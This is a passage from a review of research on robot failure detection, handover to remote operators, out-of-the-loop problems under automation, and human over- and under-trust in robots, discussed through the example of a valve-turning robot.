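*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with a clock that used no sensors and raised an alarm when an attempt had lasted too long. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. On the PushT task, FIPER caught 98% of failures but also raised an alarm in 56% of successful attempts. The clock caught every failure and raised an alarm in only 6% of successful attempts.

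A timeout is simple and useful when a robot gets stuck, but it usually comes too late to prevent a bad grasp. When Li and colleagues used a measure that rewards early alarms, the timeout no longer had a significant advantage on any task. The results in the table above are also less likely to overrate timeouts, because alarms after the failure don't count as timely.

Li and colleagues then tested whether camera evidence improves failure predictions based on the robot's own position and actions. Over 1,248 new attempts, adding it raised the score for ranking failures above successes by 0.0035, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had set 0.02 as the smallest improvement of practical value. They conclude that neither useful early warning nor any benefit from acting on it has been proven.

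### Stop first, then ask

Even a correct alarm may leave the operator very little time. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as timely if it comes at any point up to the moment of failure. More than half of the failures on their real arm were failed grasps, which happened an average of 4.7 seconds into the attempt. For these, an alarm at the very start would have given the operator less than five seconds on average.

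A direct handover works only if

warning time > time to understand and take over + loop delay

If the robot warns the operator two seconds before a problem and the signal's round trip takes half a second, the operator has a second and a half to look at the scene, work out what is wrong and correct it. People often need several seconds to take over, so the robot should usually put itself in a safe state before asking for help. The operator can then take as long as necessary.

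The safe state depends on what the robot is doing. For the robot at the valve, these defaults follow from the mechanics, though a plant would have to check them against its own hazards:

| When the alarm comes | Sensible default | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is moving through open space | Stop and hold still | The arm continues into a pipe |
| The open gripper is pressing on the rim | Back away along the same path | An arm that freezes keeps pressing |
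| The gripper is holding a container | Stop, keep the grip, and lower the container if there is a surface below | The container falls if the power goes off |
| The wheel is partly turned | Stop turning and ease the force, but keep hold | The stem stays under strain |

Cutting the power is rarely the best first response, since it makes an arm like Spot's collapse. Stopping with the power on can also be unsafe. A half-closed valve may be worse than a fully open or closed one, a walking robot may be halfway up some stairs, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. In such cases, the robot must be able to finish the step or return to the last safe point without help. If it can do neither, it should ask before starting.

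Some handovers can happen at a planned point rather than in response to an alarm. *Assistron* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language-action model brings the arm to an object. When the software detects imminent contact, it suspends the model's control of the gripper and gives the fine work to the person. The operator can expect the handover but has to be available every time.

A robot can also pass control to another model. In *AEGIS* (2026), a detector calls in a stronger control model only for the steps it flags. The robot recovered about five percentage points more of its failing tasks this way than when it used the stronger model equally often at random or on a fixed budget. *AEGIS* cautions that a detector can predict failures accurately without being effective at preventing them.

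In principle, the robot could respond according to the kind of failure, for example by trying again after a missed grasp or asking the user after going for the wrong target. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector outputs the three most likely kinds of failure out of several. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, those three included the correct kind about 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. That's too unreliable for deciding whether a robot may try again near something fragile.

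### What the operator needs at the handover

A robot that needs help might send the message "Grip on valve 4 slipped after a quarter turn. Wheel is free. Try another grasp?" A message that only reads "Help needed" gives the operator almost no information. The operator also needs to see the last few seconds of video, how hard the gripper is pressing, and what the robot will do if nobody answers.

How much detail a request for help needs depends on the helper. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes an earlier robot by Tellex and colleagues that chose the request most likely to get the right response, using a longer description when a short one would be ambiguous. Its method didn't account for differences in what helpers know about the scene or the robot's controls. For example, an operator who has just switched from another robot may not know which valve is number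 4.

Some requests for help aren't worth making. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a system for mobile robots that uses past requests to learn when help is likely to improve progress, depending partly on the operator's expertise. For example, a robot in a dead end may benefit from a new waypoint, but not if the operator can't see a way out. If a step is dangerous and nobody can help, the robot should still stay stopped.

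A robot's arm may jump when the operator takes over. This can happen if the arm copies the position of a handle and has moved while the handle stayed still, or if a joystick sets the arm's speed and the operator is already pushing it. The software can prevent this by waiting to hand over control until the handle matches the arm's position or the joystick is back at its centre.

### When the robot steps in unasked

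A robot can also take control from the person steering it without being asked. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Affective Shared Autonomy* with 30 people, who controlled two robot arms by moving two matching arms and could see the robot arms only on a screen. The participants used the robot arms to put blocks in a cup, fit test tubes into a rack, and hold a tube with one arm while dropping a block into it with the other.

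Liang and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of ten. One group steered without help. In the second, the robot stepped in according to the geometry of the task. In the third, it stepped in when software classified the person as frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second, based on their face, pulse and arm movements. In both assisted groups, the robot took over one of its arms and moved it towards an object while the person controlled the other. The operator's handle moved with the assisted arm, so the two matched when the operator regained control.

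| | No help | Geometry-based help | Emotion-based help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the test-tube task completed | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Average time on that task | 155 s | 134 s | 140 s |
| Mental workload on that task (0–10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Self-ratings as focused or happy | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Feeling of overall control (0–10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that people with emotion-based help were focused or happy more often and felt more in control. But this group completed the least of the hardest task, the test-tube task, and rated its mental workload highest. With only ten people per group and no significance tests on these measures, any of these differences could be due to chance.

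The emotion software was also a weak basis for deciding when to intervene. It correctly identified which of seven states a person was in only 26% of the time. People reported being focused most of the time, so always guessing "focused" would probably have been more accurate. Any benefit from this kind of help may therefore have had little to do with identifying emotions correctly.

The most useful finding is that people overlooked the on-screen message that appeared when assistance began, because they were concentrating so hard on the camera picture. Some then briefly fought the robot for control of the arm. People could tell from the moving handle that the robot had taken over, but only after it had done so. A signal drawn next to the gripper in the camera picture, or a short vibration in the handle before it moves, would be harder to miss. The robot could also wait for the operator to loosen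 their grip before it takes control of the arm.

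## Do operators lose track of what an autonomous robot is doing?

People who watch automation instead of doing the work themselves often lose track of what it is doing. Researchers disagree about how serious this "out-of-the-loop" problem is for trained operators. Most of the experiments used flight tasks, simulated plants or simple computer games, and only a few used robots.

### What automation leaves to the operator

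The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator also has to watch for faults, which people do badly, and take over when one occurs, which requires skills that watching doesn't maintain.

An experienced operator changing a setting manually can bring the plant smoothly to the new level in a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in one direction and then the other. The feel for how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so taking over requires more skill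 than ordinary operation.

As a robot becomes more reliable, its operator gets less practice at taking over. Suppose a robot closes 20 valves a day and fails on one in 200, so the operator takes over about once every ten working days. If engineers reduce the failure rate to one in 2,000, the operator takes over about once every 100 working days and gets a tenth of the practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

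Operators also need to know the current situation. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They needed the time because forming predictions and decisions takes longer than reading the dials. Similarly, someone who has just steered an arm to a valve knows that its elbow barely cleared a pipe, but someone who tapped the valve may have missed this while watching the same video. They would need to know about the pipe if they had to back the arm out.

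Operators find it hard to watch a robot closely enough to keep track of what it is doing. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, writes that after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because they can copy down numbers without thinking about them.

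Some decisions are also impossible for a person to check. The São Paulo controller described earlier simulates 20,000 possible arm movements a second, so its operator can only judge whether the arm seems to be going to the right valve by a sensible route.

Automation can even hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a gradually failing engine. The crew didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before they regained control. Similarly, a robot arm that pushes harder against a corroded valve could look normal on video until something breaks, so the screen would have to show force as well as movement.

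### What happened when the automation failed

Endsley and Kiris studied this problem in a 1995 experiment. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system (a program that applies stored rules), then had to continue without it when it failed. Those who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of control participants had kept while the system was working made a large difference, which suggested that an intermediate level of automation might avoid the problem.

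Kaber and Endsley then compared ten levels of automation. Thirty students played a game in which boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre, and there were too many to eliminate them all. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both did each of four tasks: monitoring the screen, coming up with strategies, choosing one and carrying it out.

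Each student played for four ten-minute periods. In two of them, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked about the situation. Four of the ten levels show how differently the results came out:

| Level | Who makes the plans | Who chooses | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
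| Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes dealt with |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes dealt with, but poor recovery after a failure |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed and better understanding, but poor recovery after a failure |

Students understood the priorities and the state of the game better at the four levels of automation where they didn't have to choose the strategy alone. These included full automation, so awareness didn't simply fall as automation increased. Kaber and Endsley attribute the better understanding to the lighter load, which left students more time to take in the situation.

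But students who understood the situation better didn't always recover better. They recovered poorly at the two levels where they lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think the students were concentrating on future boxes and ignoring what was happening at that moment. A robot operator who queues several jobs could have the same trouble. If they are marking the sixth valve when the gripper slips on the second, they may understand the overall job well and still miss the slip.

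The game was a much easier test of vigilance than most robot work. The automation failed every three or four minutes on average, so the students had good reason to expect a failure. The experiment can't show how people respond to a failure after six months without one.

### From advising to deciding

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments of this kind. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves routine work but makes performance worse when the automation fails, much as taller trees fall harder.

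The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and tested whether the results followed the same order. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
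| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These numbers measure how consistent the effects were, not how large. In an experiment with two conditions, any statistically significant difference counts as +1 or −1, even if it is only a few tenths of a second.

The gain in routine performance is clear, but the evidence for the costs is weaker. The meta-analysis used one-sided tests, which consider only effects in the predicted direction, and found p-values of 0.031 for performance after a failure and 0.049 for awareness. With two-sided tests, the values would be about 0.06 and 0.10, and neither effect would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect on workload was not significant even with a one-sided test.

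The meta-analysis also suggested that the step that matters most is from automation that gathers and analyses information to automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. One explanation is the generation effect, in which people remember things better when they have produced them themselves. Operators have to understand the situation to work out what to do, but they can accept the automation's decision without that understanding.

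However, the figure of −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, the only ones that measured performance after a failure, according to the results listed for each. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and both experiments came from researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible and has a good psychological reason behind it, but two experiments don't establish it.

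With a tap-to-act interface, the operator decides which valve to close, and the robot decides how to grip it and which path to take. If the generation effect applies, operators should keep a good idea of what the robot is trying to do but a poor idea of how. They would then notice the robot heading for the wrong valve more readily than a bad grip on the right one. The airline pilots described earlier fit this pattern, because they were especially poor at spotting errors in how the automation would carry out an instruction.

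### The dispute over trained operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments included students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the idea with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. Eight crews of three used software that helped them work through test procedures for a pressure-relief system. The software ran at four settings, from manual to highly automated, and in every scenario a valve failed to close.

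Crews with more automation didn't handle the stuck valve any worse. Their situation awareness, measured with a questionnaire after each scenario, even improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted level-of-automation models for some time. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a presentation about their route to "disillusionment", lists studies that began in 1997, most of them in the same simulator laboratory. In a reply to a critic, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, results from a game with coloured boxes can't predict what will happen in a control room, however many such experiments researchers combine.

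Wickens and colleagues dispute the conclusion on five grounds:

- **What failed.** The valve failed, while the software continued to work correctly. Software designed to help with faults could well make a crew better at handling one.
- **How awareness was measured.** The questionnaire asked which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
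- **What the crews reported.** Their own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, but the paper gave these ratings little weight.
- **How many crews took part.** Eight may be too few to reveal a difference.
- **What was missing.** The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Mica Endsley agrees with four of these points but disagrees with the first, because many real automation problems begin with an equipment fault. She adds that crews were probably expecting a stuck valve after the first scenario, and that a checklist with no competing task is unlikely to put anyone out of the loop. She also argues that the effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that don't find it can't disprove it.

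The criticism about the number of crews is serious. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two settings has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. That is a large effect, and a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant. The criticism of the questionnaire is weaker. Jamieson and his co-author reply that no measure of situation awareness has been sufficiently validated for process control, so a different measure might not have settled the question.

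Other tests with realistic work suggest that automation has some drawbacks. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for a nuclear power plant and found that a high level of automation led to good performance and lower workload, but reduced awareness. Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers software for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the software than without it when it was reliable, and tended to do worse when it was unreliable, though the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

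Accident reports show that experienced people can lose track of what automation is doing. Endsley classified 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents and found that 58% involved poor awareness or a crew that was out of the loop. Because the sample included only automation-related cases, it doesn't show how often pilots kept track, or whether less automation would have prevented more accidents than it caused.

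A robot turning a valve could meet both kinds of failure. A wheel that has rusted solid is an equipment fault, like the stuck valve in the simulator, and the nuclear study gives some reason to think that automation needn't make such faults harder to handle. If the robot chooses the wrong grasp, the automation itself has failed, which the study doesn't test.

Operators may also anticipate failures better in practice than in experiments, where failures usually happen at random and participants can't learn when to expect them. Somebody who works with the same robot every day can learn that it misjudges black surfaces or clear plastic, and watch more carefully when it approaches either.

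### Steering doesn't guarantee awareness

A remote operator can be confused about a robot even when nothing is automated. In studies of search-and-rescue robots, operators who were steering the robot spent much of their time working out where it was. Feng and colleagues point out that a remote operator's awareness of the surroundings depends entirely on what the robot sends back. They also say that when this feedback is limited, experienced operators maintain their awareness better than novices, who depend more on explicit cues and act more cautiously.

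Steering a robot with joysticks forces the operator to attend to the gripper and the next few centimetres of its path, but can leave little attention for anything else. Tap-to-act frees some of that attention. An operator who uses it to look around with a second camera could end up knowing more about the scene than one who is steering, but will know less if they answer emails instead.

Research on driving supports this distinction. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that when people do other tasks, their awareness is worse than in manual driving, both with cruise control that keeps a safe distance and with automation that also steers. Drivers can look away much more easily when the automation steers, since with cruise control they still have to watch the road. Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving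 on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) describes the later evidence on partial automation as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

The most relevant experiment with a robot agrees with the lumberjack effect. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations. Of all the experiments in the meta-analysis, theirs showed the most consistent fall in awareness as automation increased, along with the most consistent improvement in routine performance and the most consistent fall in workload. This suggests that a designer can't infer from low workload and quick results that the operator still knows what the arm is doing.

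The user studies of tap-to-act interfaces described earlier reveal little about what operators knew while the robot was working. Researchers could find out by freezing the task halfway through a grasp and asking operators which valve the arm is approaching, what is next to its elbow and what it will do next. Operators who steer the robot themselves should answer the same questions, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether gaps in operators' knowledge came from the automation or from the camera view.

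### How long does it take to regain control?

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took between two and three seconds on average to take back control. They responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone.

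The average of two or three seconds covers only the time to the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. The driver may not understand the situation by then, and the response may be a poor one. Some drivers also take longer than average, and these slow responses cause most of the danger. A driver who has stopped watching, like the safety driver in Uber's fatal test crash in 2018, may not respond in time.

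These times are probably shorter than a remote robot operator needs. A driver sees the road directly and has usually practiced for years with the same pedals and steering wheel. A robot operator has to interpret a flat, slightly delayed picture, and may also need to find out how the arm is folded, which direction the joystick will move it and whether the gripper is holding anything.

However, most robot arms can safely stop and wait for the operator, unlike a car on a motorway. The driving figures therefore matter most for robots that can't, such as one carrying a leaking container or balancing on stairs.

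Bainbridge drew similar distinctions for process plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the plant can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can take over. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic. If an automatic response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

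Between these cases, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. With a robot arm, this might be backing it away along the path it came by. Operators can learn this on a simulator, and it requires much less understanding of the scene than regrasping the valve does.

### Giving the work back from time to time

One remedy is to have people do the automated task themselves now and then. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical.

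Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested a version of this in a flight simulation. During three 30-minute sessions, people monitored an automated engine display while flying the aircraft and managing its fuel. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly did. For other participants, the task stayed automated throughout.

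All the groups missed many automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that were given the ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures after the computer took over again than they had before. Manual control took up 11% of the 90 minutes, which is a modest amount of time if the improvement lasts. The experiment followed people only for the rest of the three sessions, so it doesn't establish whether one manual period a day would be enough.

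Practising by steering the robot directly also carries risk. Novices in the household-object experiment described earlier caused more major collisions when they moved the gripper directly, so a live radioactive container would be a bad thing to practise on. An operator could instead steer to an easy valve in an open area. Bainbridge notes that a very primitive simulator is adequate for learning the basic behaviour of a process, but that learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends training general strategies for solving problems rather than specific responses.

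Artificial failures could also keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warns against adding them to the automation because operators would stop trusting it. A simulator avoids this problem because operators know that its faults are part of the exercise.

### Changing the amount of automation during the work

*What to Automate* (Taylor et al., 2013) traces many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers who fix its type and level in advance. With adaptive automation, the level changes during the work. In an example from Ballas (1992), a pilot has two tasks. When one becomes harder, the computer takes over the other, and when the difficulty returns to normal, the pilot does both again.

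This differs from giving work back regularly, because it removes a task when the operator is busiest. It can prevent overload, but the operator has to resume a task that has changed. Ballas considers displays for such intermittent work challenging to design. A robot operator who gets an arm back after two minutes would at least need to know where it has moved, what it has touched and which step comes next.

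Automation can also adapt in the other direction, by giving people more to do. In the flight simulation, one group received manual control only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both groups improved, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer this more complicated rule. Its main attraction is that people who are already monitoring well don't lose time to manual work.

Bainbridge describes several difficulties with systems that automatically switch tasks between people and the computer. People must know which tasks the computer is doing, or they become confused in the same way as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. They need time to change from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment. They also may not want help when designers expect them to. In one study, people let the computer handle most decisions when there was little to do, but often overrode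 it when the load was heavy.

A robot could avoid some of this by changing its level of automation only between tasks, after asking the operator. It might offer to inspect three gauges by itself while the operator deals with a difficult valve. If it took over the valve halfway through a turn, the operator would have to work out who was controlling what in the middle of a difficult task.

### Leaving the operator one real job

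A third remedy is to keep the operator responsible for part of every task. In Kaber and Endsley's game, people recovered from failures significantly better at levels of automation where they helped carry out the actions, for example by selecting boxes one at a time. The computer could still help while leaving them some of the current work.

The operator's job has to affect the result. Copying numbers into a log doesn't qualify, and neither does approving every plan without reading it. Duplicating the computer's work isn't a good solution either. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance because the operator made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer's.

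At the valve, the operator could choose the final grasp while the robot plans the path. This might not make the robot much less successful at grasping. In the comparison of point-and-click strategies described earlier, people who placed the grasp themselves picked up about as many objects as those who received suggestions. To place a grasp, the operator has to look at the rim, the gap behind it and the neighbouring pipes, which they would also need to know about if the grip slipped. But that experiment didn't test whether people who placed their own grasps noticed failures sooner.

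Turning the wheel would be another suitable job. Once Spot has gripped the valve, its operator already controls the force with a joystick and can tell from how the wheel responds whether it is moving freely. But the operator has to be available for every valve, and a poor connection makes the job slower and harder.

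## Do operators trust robots more than they should?

Operators rely on robots too much in some situations and too little in others, and one person can do both in the same shift. An operator may stop watching the robot because they are tired or busy, or because they have decided it doesn't need watching. Whether stopping is a mistake depends on how often the robot fails at that job and how serious a failure would be.

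### Matching trust to the robot

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for at least 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators did the opposite and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use "overtrust" for the attitude, but robot researchers often use it for the behaviour, such as following a robot that has just got lost.

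Trust can be right on average and still lead to bad choices, so Lee and See add two more properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. Specificity is whether that trust is tied to particular functions and situations rather than to the machine as a whole.

Suppose a plant has 100 painted valves and 100 black ones, and the robot's depth sensor detects the black ones poorly. The robot grips 95% of the painted valves and 70% of the black ones, while an operator who steers grips 85% of both. Leaving every valve to the robot yields 165 good grips, and steering every time yields 170. An operator who knows about the difference and steers only for the black valves gets 180. An operator who knows only that the robot succeeds 82.5% of the time overall would steer every time and get ten fewer good grips.

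### The fire alarm experiment

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence of over-trust in robots. The researchers recruited 26 people at Georgia Tech without telling them about any emergency. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each person to a conference room. It guided 13 people efficiently and the other 13 badly. With the second group, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it found the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

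The participants then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, with its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was marked with exit signs.

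All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it lose its way minutes earlier. Thirteen is a small sample, but if fewer than about 79% of such people were willing to follow it, there would be less than a 5% chance that all 13 would follow.

The researchers then tested how badly the robot had to behave before people stopped following it. In two follow-up conditions, "broken robot" and "immobilized robot", the robot stopped working on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In a third, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* gives the sizes of most of the groups. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) has the totals for all 42 participants, and Gizmodo has the results for the dark room. The remaining figures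 follow by subtraction.

| Condition | People | Followed the robot | Waited beside it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good guidance earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad guidance earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot declared broken (two versions) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot points to the dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two people squeezed past a couch into the dark room. Two more stood next to the robot until the researchers fetched them. All six people in this condition later said they wouldn't trust the robot again.

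### Why did people follow it?

Following the robot in the main experiment wasn't obviously a mistake, because it pointed to a real exit. Gizmodo suggests that people may have assumed the robot was programmed to pick the best way out, perhaps because the fire was near the entrance. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room isn't necessarily wrong about where a fire is. The dark room is a much clearer case of over-trust. Four of the six people there failed to leave by the door they knew, but with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

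Participants may also have trusted the experimenters more than the robot. Few people expect a university study that pays $10 to put them in danger. Wagner reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their confusion scores changed noticeably. Someone who suspects an exercise may follow the robot because it is plainly part of the exercise.

A study by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner summarises, avoids this problem because the students didn't know they were in an experiment, so they can't have been relying on an experimenter to keep them safe. A robot asked them to let it through a secure door shortly after they had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway. They may have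 thought a bomb very unlikely, so opening the door doesn't mean they trusted the robot completely.

Another possibility is that participants in the fire experiment didn't see an alternative. Few noticed the exit sign, and they concentrated on the robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) gave people an alternative in a simulated evacuation, where a crowd of animated characters went one way and the robot pointed another. People were more willing to follow the robot when it explained its directions. So a robot can persuade some people to follow it even when they can see another option, at least when they are sitting safely at a computer.

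Even without a crowd to follow, people usually know one other way out, the door they came in by, and evacuees tend to use it even when another is closer. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during what 112 people thought was a different experiment, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers report that 95.28% followed it, which fits 101 of 106 people and suggests that a few were left out of the count. So the original result, from 26 students, wasn't a fluke, although Wagner worked on both experiments. But this robot also led people to a real exit, so the result is better evidence that people will follow a robot than that they trust it too much.

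The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot had become an "authority figure", but none of these experiments tests that directly. A fair test would compare the same robot with and without the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side.

Evacuees also have less control than operators. An evacuee can't influence the robot and can only choose between its directions and their own intuition, as Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) point out in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. The operator of a valve robot can look through another camera, ask for a different grasp or stop the arm. The fire experiment is still a warning about how people may behave under time pressure with little information, and an operator whose video has just frozen near a leaking pipe could be in a similar position.

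### Complacency and automation bias

Studies of pilots and plant operators are closer to a robot operator's work. Researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor automation less than they should, and "automation bias" when people rely on its output instead of looking for themselves. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the automation gave no warning, for example when the robot's elbow is pressing on a pipe and no alarm sounds. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving valve 5 because the robot highlighted it, even though the work order names valve 4.

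Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that both problems come largely from how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have other tasks to do at the same time. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did other tasks in a flight simulation like the one described earlier while an automated system monitored the engine display. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The problem disappeared when they had only the display to watch.

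People therefore watch a system less closely when it performs steadily and they have other tasks to do. A good tap-to-act robot creates both conditions, because it usually succeeds and frees the operator to do other work.

Experts are also susceptible. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had professional pilots fly a simulator in which a message falsely reported an engine fire, though the other instruments looked normal. Nearly all the pilots who got the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that hadn't been there. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias. Working in a team doesn't prevent it either.

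But a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Moray and Inagaki argue that researchers first need a standard for how often a person ought to have looked. Someone with three displays can't watch all of them constantly, and it makes sense to look least at the one that fails least. If a robot improves from one failure in 100 grasps to one in 1,000, a failure has to do ten times as much harm as before to justify a five-second check. A warehouse operator moving cardboard boxes may be right to stop checking. The same habit is dangerous with a container of radioactive liquid, because a failure could still do enough harm to justify the five seconds. Operators learn how often a robot fails by watching it, but they may never have seen the harm its worst failure can do.

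### When people reject a robot that works

Unlike in the smoke-filled hallway, a bad first experience with a robot in a virtual maze made people less likely to use it again. Robinette and colleagues recruited people online and let them choose, before each of two mazes, whether to use a guide robot. Some people could win a bonus for getting out quickly, while others had to escape within a time limit to survive a simulated emergency. The robot either went directly to the exit in about 30 seconds, took a roundabout route of about 90 seconds, or led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. Reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot performed badly, and the people who reported less trust were much less likely to use it in the second maze.

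The researchers had tried other failures first and dropped them because people didn't recognise them as failures. In one, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. In another, the robot kept driving into a wall, and people didn't understand what had gone wrong. The 53% drop therefore describes obvious failures, and a robot that fails in a less obvious way can keep its users' trust for a long time.

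Other research also found that people react strongly to visible errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. Those who had watched the algorithm work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found a similar reaction to a system that helped people spot soldiers in photographs. Telling people why the system might make mistakes made them trust it more, even when the extra trust wasn't justified.

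Operators may also have good reasons to overrule a robot. Feng and colleagues note that the operator of a ground robot may refuse terrain that the robot classifies as passable, or drive on despite its warnings. They propose measuring how much the operator and the robot agree. But the two could agree and both be wrong, for example by mistaking deep mud for solid ground. Finding out whose judgement was wrong requires a record of what happened to robots that drove on that terrain.

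False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. When the event is rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. If the robot rarely failed, the failure detector described earlier would raise about 103 false alarms for every six useful ones. Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are correct. An operator who did this with the failure detector would answer about one alarm in 18. If they couldn't tell useful alarms from false ones, they would have only about a one-in-three chance of answering any of the six useful ones.

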